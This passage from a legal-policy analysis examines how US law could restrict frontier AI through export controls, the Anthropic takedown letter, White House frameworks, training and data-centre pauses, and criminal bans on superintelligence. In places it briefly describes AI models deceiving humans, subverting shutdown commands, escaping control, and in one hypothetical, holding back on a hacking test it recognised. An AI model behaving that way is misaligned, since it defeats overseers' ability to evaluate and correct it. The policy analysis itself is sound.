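Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested a different theory before the letter became public. The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might itself be technology, and the user has plainly received it. The theory avoids the problem of release, but it does not fit Lutnick's letter, which controlled the models by name and identified neither a dangerous kind of answer nor a controlled item that such answers would help build. The theory would also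 justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking everything, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

The order also applied to every foreign person in the world, although the military intelligence provision concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that a model this good at hacking could be useful to those countries' spies, but it found no precedent for using the provision so broadly. Under the published rules, Legion seems to have had the better argument about ordinary users.

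The government would have a much stronger case if it controlled only the weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. Such an order would not affect customers, because the weights never leave the developer's servers, but it would affect the developer's researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. These researchers are a large part of the industry's talent, and Rozenshtein warns that a company might need some of them to fix the flaw that had alarmed the government.

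The deemed export rule is also the part of export law that comes closest to restricting domestic training. It does not depend on whether a model has gone on sale, so Commerce could try to apply it to weights during a training run. The developer would then have to take foreign staff off the project or get licences for them. That could slow the run badly, but a company with enough American engineers could still finish it.

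### The June order and the September accord

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that took a milder approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. They can also ask whether a model still under development will be covered.

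The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section where it appears, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick's letter therefore went against the spirit of the order but did not breach it.

OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the letter, was restricted. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a general launch. In early August officials and the leading developers agreed on the framework that the June order had called for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the government did not publish the framework.

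On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal safety controls and monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reported that it might lead to federal legislation.

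The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. A company could meet every deadline in the middle of a training run without changing the run.

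### Whether this amounts to licensing

In August, the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It said the government's steps had together created a licensing regime, though no single step had done so. It called the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

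The Center worries most about secrecy. An administration could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release, and nobody outside would know. The Center gives the example of a government that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. It concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate", and it objects to the lack of rules rather than the power itself. It wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Free-market critics also dislike the method. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer compared it to a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory and predicted that companies would delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model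 takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

The administration answers that it faced a specific danger, used a power Congress had given it, and lifted the restriction once the danger had passed. Lutnick tied the withdrawal to the bureau's assessment of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Kessler told the House that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and he named the June order as the current framework, though he expected more rules to follow. Asked why his bureau did not write more rules in advance, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". This argument has some merit, because a fixed rule written in May 2026 would probably not have covered the flaw that Amazon found in June.

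But Kessler also told the hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the voluntary process. He came close to conceding the Center's point. The June letter imposed a licence requirement, and OpenAI behaved as though it needed a licence for GPT-5.6. The September accord, by contrast, does not require any official to approve anything.

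The threat also works without a clear legal basis. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. If it had sued, its best models would have stayed offline until a judge ruled. Any developer with a product on sale is in the same position. A developer still training a model has less to lose because that model has no customers yet, but Commerce could still threaten the existing models whose revenue funds the training.

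### Chips in foreign data centres

Export controls affect training most directly when the developer is foreign, because almost every developer needs American-designed chips. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

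This rule has a stronger legal basis than the Anthropic order because it applies the licence requirement to the chips. Nobody disputes that a chip is an item or that shipping one abroad is an export. Unlike any of the measures against Anthropic, the rule can also prevent a model from being trained.

Cutting off access to overseas chips would probably delay Chinese developers more than stop them. Moonshot, a leading one, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

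### Company A under existing powers

Company A plans to train its model in California and use it only internally, so it exports nothing as long as its foreign staff cannot access the weights. Commerce could send it an is-informed letter covering the weights. The company would then have to exclude those employees or get licences for them, but it could continue training without them. The President could try to cut off its chips under the Defense Production Act, but no president has done that to an AI developer, and a court might well block it. The government would have much more influence once Company A wanted to sell the model, because a letter like the one to Anthropic could then end every customer's access in an evening.

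## Pauses: temporary halts on training or data centres

The US government took two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening with one letter. Its existing powers would not let it halt frontier training across the American industry, but Congress could do that by ordering a pause. A pause is also easier to write than a licensing law, because nobody has to judge individual models.

### The four terms of a pause

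A pause has to define what stops, whom it binds, what starts it and what ends it. The 2023 open letter was vague about the first and last. It asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". Nobody can measure in advance how powerful a system will be, and the letter set a minimum length but no maximum.

Whether a halt is legally a pause or a prohibition depends on how it ends. If the statute sets an end date, work can restart then unless the legislature acts again. If the halt lasts until an agency issues rules, the agency controls when work can restart. But if the statute names no end, or one that requires another statute, the halt is a prohibition even if it is called a pause. Congress can repeal any ban whenever it likes, so adding "until Congress passes a new law" does not change the ban's legal effect.

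PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in May 2023, calls for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. It would allow training to resume only if developers could guarantee safety, so the pause would be permanent if no developer ever could.

Two American bills and two older halts on biological research set the terms as follows.

| Measure | What stops | Whom it binds | What starts it | What ends it |
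| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 4214 (bill, 2026) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Anyone who builds them in the United States | Enactment | New laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres that expressly lift the halt |
| Pause clause of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill, 2026) | Development of systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Any person or entity | Enactment | A new federal department has its staff and has issued rules |
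| Cambridge, Massachusetts (1976) | The riskier recombinant DNA experiments | Laboratories in the city | A city council vote | A date, which the council postponed |
| US virus research (2014) | New federal funding for certain experiments | Researchers who take federal money | A White House announcement | A new policy for reviewing such projects |

### S. 4214 stops construction

The moratorium in the data-centre bill of March 2026 applies only to the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centres, according to the U.S. Senate text. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the bill more broadly in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, saying it would enact "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

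A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each take 20 kilowatts. This second test does not mention AI, so it would also cover a large supercomputer built for weather forecasting. Half-finished projects would have to stop, because construction could neither "commence or proceed". The bill does not define "upgrading". Replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count, since the definition of a data centre includes its server racks, but a developer could call replacing broken chips a repair.

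Under a moratorium on new data centres, training could continue on existing chips, and runs could keep growing for a while. A company that used a tenth of its chips for its largest run, for example, could make later runs up to ten times larger without a new building. That is more than a year's growth at the fourfold to fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI measured. Because the same data centres train models and serve users, the company could also move chips from paying customers to training. The moratorium might therefore make existing AI scarcer and more expensive before it slowed the training of frontier models.

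The bill sets no fine or prison term for illegal construction. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, noise, emissions and wages, among other things, but the reports would not have to cover the models trained there.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs, take no subsidies and avoid raising consumers' electricity bills or worsening climate change, and local communities could reject them. One of these laws would also have to expressly lift the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the Act without meeting any of these conditions,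 so they are a political programme that does not legally bind it. Under the test above, S. 4214 is a prohibition on new AI data centres.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and use, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries could meet that standard, and the United States itself could not while its own moratorium lasted.

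The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day Sanders introduced it, and had taken no further action by the end of May.

### The Sanders–Casar pause depends on a new department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would stop development itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would therefore lead into a licensing system,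 but the bill's separate ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar call for a regulator that is "up and running" with "clear rules and model review processes". The summary gives no deadline. The clause is a genuine pause because an agency can meet this condition without another vote in Congress.

Starting a department takes time. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was formed largely by absorbing 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire scarce specialists, many of them from companies just barred from doing their main work. Major federal rules also often take more than a year to write. "Fully staffed" is a strange test too, because federal departments almost always have vacancies.

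The executive branch could lengthen or shorten the halt. A President who wanted it to last could delay appointments, while one who disliked it could appoint people quickly and approve minimal rules. President Trump would probably do the latter. Roll Call reported that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in the week the sponsors published their bill. Congress could reduce both risks by specifying what the rules must contain and setting an end date for the halt. But if the department hadn't finished the rules by that date, training would resume without any.

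People who share the sponsors' worries may still object to a halt that has no end. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, can see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He opposes the bill because it adds a permanent, unilateral ban.

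### Two halts on biological research

American governments have paused risky research before. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA work, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Harvard was planning a new laboratory for this work, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings about the plan.

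On 7 July 1976 the Cambridge city council voted for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest of four containment levels. Less risky work continued. The council relied on the city's general power to protect public health, but it framed the halt as a "good faith" moratorium, and Harvard and MIT complied without testing that power in court. During the halt, a review board of residents, mostly laypeople, heard evidence from scientists on both sides. The council extended the halt, then replaced it in February 1977 with an ordinance that required every laboratory in the city to follow the NIH guidelines and take some extra precautions.

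Cambridge's ordinance covered privately funded research, which the federal guidelines did not, so biotechnology companies that came later had to obey it too. This usefully supports the case for a law binding private AI developers. The moratorium is weaker support, because two universities with reputations to protect agreed to it and it applied only within the city.

The federal government took a different approach in 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better able to spread between mammals through the air. This needed no new statute, because the government can choose which research it funds. Officials asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily, but could not compel them. The pause initially affected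 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a policy for reviewing such projects before funding them.

A similar funding pause would have little effect on frontier AI, because investors and customers pay for it. The government could refuse to buy from companies that kept training, but they could give up the contracts and continue. To bind private developers, Congress would need to regulate the activity itself, as Cambridge did.

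Cambridge set an end date for its halt and, although the council missed it, the whole process took seven months, while the funding pause had no end date and lasted more than three years. Two cases can't prove much, but they give reason to doubt that the Sanders–Casar pause would be short, because it would rely on a whole new department, whereas the funding pause only required officials to write one policy.

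### Whether the time would make AI safer

The case for pausing assumes that people would use the time to make AI safer, that the halt would hold, and that the delay's downsides would be smaller than the risk it removed.

Supporters of S. 4214 argued that a construction moratorium would buy time for strong federal rules, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Cambridge is a good precedent, because the council did write rules while the laboratories waited. But its job was much easier, because the NIH had already published technical standards and the council mainly had to extend them to everyone. No comparable standard exists for preventing a highly capable model from escaping control, so a new AI department could finish its rules before anyone knew how to make such a model safe.

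This is why Marcus's condition, which requires progress on alignment as well as regulation, fits the argument better than the bill's. But it would be much harder to write into law, because somebody would have to decide when progress was sufficient.

A pause does not make anyone do safety research, and S. 4214 provides no money for it. Developers might move staff onto safety, since existing models would still be available to study. They might also spend the months finding more efficient training methods, which would make the first model trained after the pause more powerful. Kaplan raised the same worry about limits on pretraining loss.

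### Whether the halt would hold

A halt on construction is easier to check than a halt on training. Inspectors can spot a building site in person or in satellite images, but a chip training a model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. S. 4214 would halt construction, which would affect training only slowly. The Sanders–Casar pause would halt training itself, but inspectors would need information from inside the data centres to know whether companies were obeying it.

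Foreign rivals are a bigger problem, because a domestic pause does not bind them. Representative Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, have resisted a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied, Roll Call reports, that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for binding law, but it doesn't address competition from China.

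His bill would partly address this by directing the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls, which would slow rivals that depend on American-designed chips. A halt to American progress would also deprive those rivals of stronger models to distil. Neither the controls nor the halt would stop a foreign developer from training on chips it already has.

The strength of this objection depends largely on how far ahead American companies are. Trump treats the contest as a winner-take-all race, but he also told the United Nations that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause for a while and still be ahead. If the lead is only six months, a unilateral pause of a year would probably let developers outside American law overtake American companies. The objection is therefore strong against a long unilateral pause,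 but much weaker against a short one or one that other countries join.

### Compute that piles up

If a one-year pause stopped only training, companies could still improve their algorithms and buy chips, which they can use to serve customers. If available compute grew fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold in that year, the first large training run after the pause could use 12 times (4 × 3) as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have made the same increase in several smaller steps, each giving them a chance to notice a problem before it grew.

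Part of OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 may have come from a research backlog. If so, it was a small example of such a jump, though the delay was technical, not legal.

A pause can be designed to limit the jump. If the law also halted new data centres, the available compute would grow much less, and the jump after a one-year pause would be little more than threefold. S. 4214 is therefore more useful alongside a training pause than alone. A statute could also let companies resume in stages, capping each run at, say, twice the size of the one before until a regulator had examined the results. Algorithms would still improve under either measure, though probably more slowly at companies that could not run large experiments.

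### What a delay would cost

A pause delays any benefits of the next models, including new medicines and better defences against hackers. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would still allow progress on models below 10²⁵ operations. S. 4214, in contrast, would limit the computing power available to every kind of AI, including harmless ones.

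Suppose, for illustration, that delaying AI by a year would cause five million deaths because cures arrive late, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Counting only those deaths, a one-year pause would save lives on average if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. The findings in S. 4214 quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 per cent. On his estimate, removing a hundredth of the danger would be more than enough to justify the pause. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.01 per cent should reject the pause even if it would remove all of that risk.

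For people who take the risk as seriously as Hinton does, lost benefits are a weak objection to a pause. Foreign rivals and stored-up compute are more serious objections because they could make a pause increase the danger. A short halt seems likely to reduce the danger if it also limits new chips and other countries take part. A long American halt that covers only training could easily increase it.

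### What the companies have said

The heads of the leading companies have mostly supported slowing down if others do the same, according to statements collected in the findings of S. 4214. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the same year that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In the 2023 statement quoted in the findings, Sam Altman called for coordination among the leading developers but did not mention a pause.

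Anthropic went a little further in a 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, which discusses models that develop and improve other models. It said that if it were possible to slow the technology effectively, to gain time to deal with its implications, that "would likely be a good thing". Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* (2026) quotes this sentence but describes the company's position more strongly, as "calling for a global slow-down or even pause". Anthropic also warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure, but neither statement commits it to stopping alone.

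The companies have also made promises that do not depend on their rivals, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists three. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not make their models safe enough. The sponsors complain that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. Each company decides whether its own condition has been met, so an outsider can seldom prove a breach. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the superintelligence ban and renewed his call for a pause, OpenAI released its Astra model. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on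 superintelligent AI* (2026).

Some employees want their companies to go further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the Sanders–Casar bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence, as Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

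### What the public wants

Polls in the United States have found large majorities in favour of caution about AI. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter, YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 per cent chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, over developing AI as quickly as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought that companies should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

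The last poll came from an organisation that campaigns for a ban, and none of the three included a question about falling behind China or paying more for AI services. The polls show that politicians need not fear the general idea of a pause, but they are poor evidence of support for S. 4214 or for a halt that lasts until a new department opens.

### Company A under a pause

S. 4214 would not stop Company A's run if the company already had enough chips, but it would prevent the company from expanding its data centre for a larger successor. The Sanders–Casar pause would forbid the run, which is 48 times that bill's threshold. Even if the pause applied only once a run had used 10²⁵ operations, a data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second would reach that point in about 28 hours, with 98 per cent of the training still to do.

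## Criminal liability for building prohibited systems

The Sanders–Casar bill would enforce both its pause and its permanent ban on superintelligence with prison sentences. A company can treat a fine as a cost of the project, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence herself, so the threat of prison may influence people whom a fine would not. However, a prosecutor has to prove far more to convict someone than a licensing agency does to reject an application.

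### What a prosecutor has to prove

Every crime requires an act that a statute forbids, such as building or possessing something. Nearly all serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, called mens rea. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have followed, ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. A person acts purposely if she wants the result, knowingly if she is practically certain of it, recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if she misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The prosecutor must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that a particular defendant committed the act with the required state of mind.

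Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and perhaps none of them does or knows enough to be guilty alone. Prosecutors can charge the company instead. American courts hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their jobs, if they act at least partly for the company's benefit.

Timing is also a problem, because if the crime is building a system with a certain ability, no one can measure that ability until the system exists. The law of attempt helps, because someone who intends to commit a crime and takes a substantial step towards it is guilty of attempt even if she fails. Sanders and Casar say in their summary that the bill's penalties cover attempts. A laboratory that announced a plan to build superintelligence and started the training run could face charges long before it finished. But attempt normally requires intent, so a laboratory that trained its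 next model without much caring whether it would have the prohibited ability would probably not be guilty of attempt.

### The two definitions of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. A system counts as superintelligence under the bill if it meets either of two definitions. The first, as Stan describes it, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity, and then do it.

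The first definition depends on which people and which tasks a court uses for comparison. A model that outperforms the average adult on 80 out of 100 tasks, but outperforms the best specialists on only 30, is superintelligent only if the court compares it with the average adult. The sponsors seem to have narrowed this definition while drafting. Their summary from the announcement three weeks earlier included systems that merely "match" human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

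The second definition is easier to understand, but proving that a system meets it is harder because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. A prosecutor would have to argue from tests of smaller abilities, such as hacking or deceiving an evaluator.

### The six precursor characteristics

The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent, and this part would affect developers first. It names six traits, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and its general test is whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call between them describe five:

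- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to deceive humans;
- the ability to modify its own functions.

The sixth may concern resistance to shutdown, since the sponsors' summary lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities the new department would have to ensure are removed.

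The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of these traits. The ban on deployment expressly includes internal deployment, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave almost unrestricted. The word "develop" covers training, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the system displays one of the traits, and an unfinished model may not do so yet.

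### Recklessness, prison and the corporate death penalty

According to Reason, a reckless violation is enough for criminal punishment. A developer could be punished for knowing of a serious risk that its model could hack and going ahead without a good reason, even if it did not want such a model or was not sure it had one. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the sentence could be up to 20 years in prison "in some cases".

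Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves a company and cancels its charter, the document that gives it legal existence. American law already allows this. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses it. Prosecutors rarely seek such an order against a large company.

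The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows why they hesitate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

Dissolving an AI developer might also fail to remove the danger. A dissolved company's assets normally go to its creditors or to buyers, and the developer's model weights and chips would be among its most valuable assets. The bill therefore needs rules for what happens to the models. According to the summary, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from lesser systems. Nobody can yet reliably remove a capability from a model while leaving the rest intact, so many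 of the lesser systems might also end up being destroyed.

### A narrower bill on self-improving AI

S. 5493 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar is already planning a narrower bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on this subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win some Republican support.

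A narrow bill would drop the most contestable parts of S. 5493, such as the comparison with human ability "in most domains or tasks". But it would depend entirely on a definition of "recursive self-improvement", which nobody has written. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, but as Reason noted, that bill uses the term once and does not define it. Its first precursor characteristic is the closest thing to a definition.

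Casar also told the podcast that the limit would apply until people had better control of the situation. That sounds more like a pause than a permanent ban, and the skinny bill would need to specify who decides when control is good enough.

### A current model that speeds up research

The first precursor characteristic probably covers some models that developers already use. In November the AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI use in research and development.

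Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research depends on how a court measures it. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI caused, hypothetically, 60 per cent of the increase, then AI alone made progress 1.6 times as fast. Juries might disagree about whether that is great. A prosecutor could avoid the argument by relying on the word "automate", which requires no measurement of speed, but a defendant could reply that a model that does part of the research has not automated "the process".

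The bill's sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Those are two of the traits the bill would ban, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw models that frontier developers already have. In Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, before it has harmed anyone.

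The sponsors' best reply is that they intend this. If a model that can do AI research is the last stage before one that nobody can control, a law that applies only after that stage is useless. Sanders told reporters that it is "irresponsible" to let company leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. Criminal law also punishes plenty of harmless conduct because it could lead to harm, such as drunk driving on an empty road.

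That reply works for future training, but it doesn't deal with models that already exist.

The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a company for training a model before the law took effect. But the company would still possess the weights after that date, and possession is a separate offence. A fair statute would give the company time to report the model and then hand it over, restrict it or delete it.

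### An investor, a university and a doubtful engineer

The word "fund" could make people criminally liable even if they never work on a model. A venture capital firm that buys new shares in a frontier developer plainly funds its work. Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange probably doesn't, because the money goes to the previous owner. A customer's subscription is harder to classify, because it does pay for training. The recklessness standard makes investors easier to convict. Leading developers say openly that they use AI to speed up their research, so an investor could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The main federal offence of financing terrorism is narrower, because the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the money would pay for an attack.

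A university could break the law by keeping a copy of an AI model. Suppose its computer science department downloaded an open-weight model two years ago, and someone now publishes software that lets the model break into computers. The weights have not changed, but the system may now display a banned trait. If staff read about the discovery and keep the model, a prosecutor could call them reckless, even if they kept it to study how to make such models safer. The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for research.

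Suppose an engineer's company tests its new model for hacking ability. The model passes, but she suspects that it recognised the test and held back, and she says so in an email to her manager. She and the company continue anyway. Her email is good evidence that she knew of the risk, whereas a colleague who never thought about it was at worst negligent and has committed no crime. The law would thus put the more conscientious of the two at risk of prison. Courts do treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but only if they already believed it was highly probable. Congress could protect the engineer by exempting employees who promptly report their doubts to the regulator.

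### The rule against vague crimes

The university and the investor might argue in their defense that the statute is too vague. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it forbids and give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A court can refuse to apply a law that doesn't meet these requirements.

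The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact makes conduct criminal, not just because that fact is sometimes hard to prove. A ban on systems able to destroy humanity may be nearly impossible to enforce, but its meaning is fairly clear. The phrase "most domains or tasks" is more open to a vagueness challenge, because people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is illegal.

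The bill's weakest phrase is probably "could lead to" superintelligence. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A court applying "could lead to" would likewise have to imagine a future technology and guess which present abilities, such as memory and planning, might contribute to it.

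The listed traits are safer from a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone really did, and "greatly accelerate" is such a standard. If the list of six traits is complete, a court could use the phrase "could lead to" to narrow it. For example, the 2019 poker program Pluribus beat professional players partly by deceiving them with bluffs, but no sensible judge would think that it could lead to superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, the same phrase widens the crime to cover traits that nobody has listed.

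The state of mind the law requires also matters, because a law is less likely to catch people by surprise if it punishes only those who know what they are doing. A recklessness standard gives some of this protection, but less than a knowledge standard would. The new department could help by publishing tests and answering companies' questions, since courts tolerate more vagueness in a business rule when a company can ask an agency what it means. S. 5493 would pause advanced AI until that department was running, so the answers might come long after the first charges.

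A large developer would have the most trouble using the vagueness defence. Courts are reluctant to consider it when the defendant's own conduct clearly falls within the law, and a company that advertises its models' research ability would be in that position. Universities and small investors have a better argument, although the ban's sponsors presumably do not intend to imprison them.

### Weapons laws name a material or a purpose

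In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But under federal law, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison and up to life. A 20-year maximum applies to the related crime of helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme.

These offences are also much easier to define. Federal law defines an atomic weapon partly by its "principal purpose", which must be use as a weapon or the development of one. It separately requires a licence to possess plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can identify and weigh. The biological weapons statute covers germs and toxins held "for use as a weapon" and expressly excludes genuine research. Congress was more precise about smallpox, forbidding unauthorised people to make or possess any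 virus that can cause the disease, or any derivative of the virus's main form that shares more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must identify | State of mind | Prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic weapons | A device with a weapon as its principal purpose | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Biological weapons | A germ, toxin or delivery system held for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Up to life |
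| Smallpox | The virus, or a close genetic derivative | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| S. 5493 | A system that is superintelligent or displays a precursor characteristic | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

A frontier developer seldom has the purpose that weapons laws require. It wants to build a useful product, and the ability to hack comes with the ability to write good code. Nobody can identify a dangerous ability from a model's weights the way they can identify smallpox from its gene sequence. Training compute is the closest equivalent to a material that inspectors can measure, but it is an imperfect proxy for dangerous abilities.

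A chemist also knows before starting whether she is working with plutonium, whereas a developer may discover a banned trait in the middle of a training run. This suggests that Congress could write a better criminal law by requiring developers to test at fixed points and punishing anyone who hides a dangerous result or knowingly continues after one. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill included a stop-and-report rule of this type. A jury can decide whether a defendant saw such a result and carried on.

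### Tennessee's proposal to make training a felony

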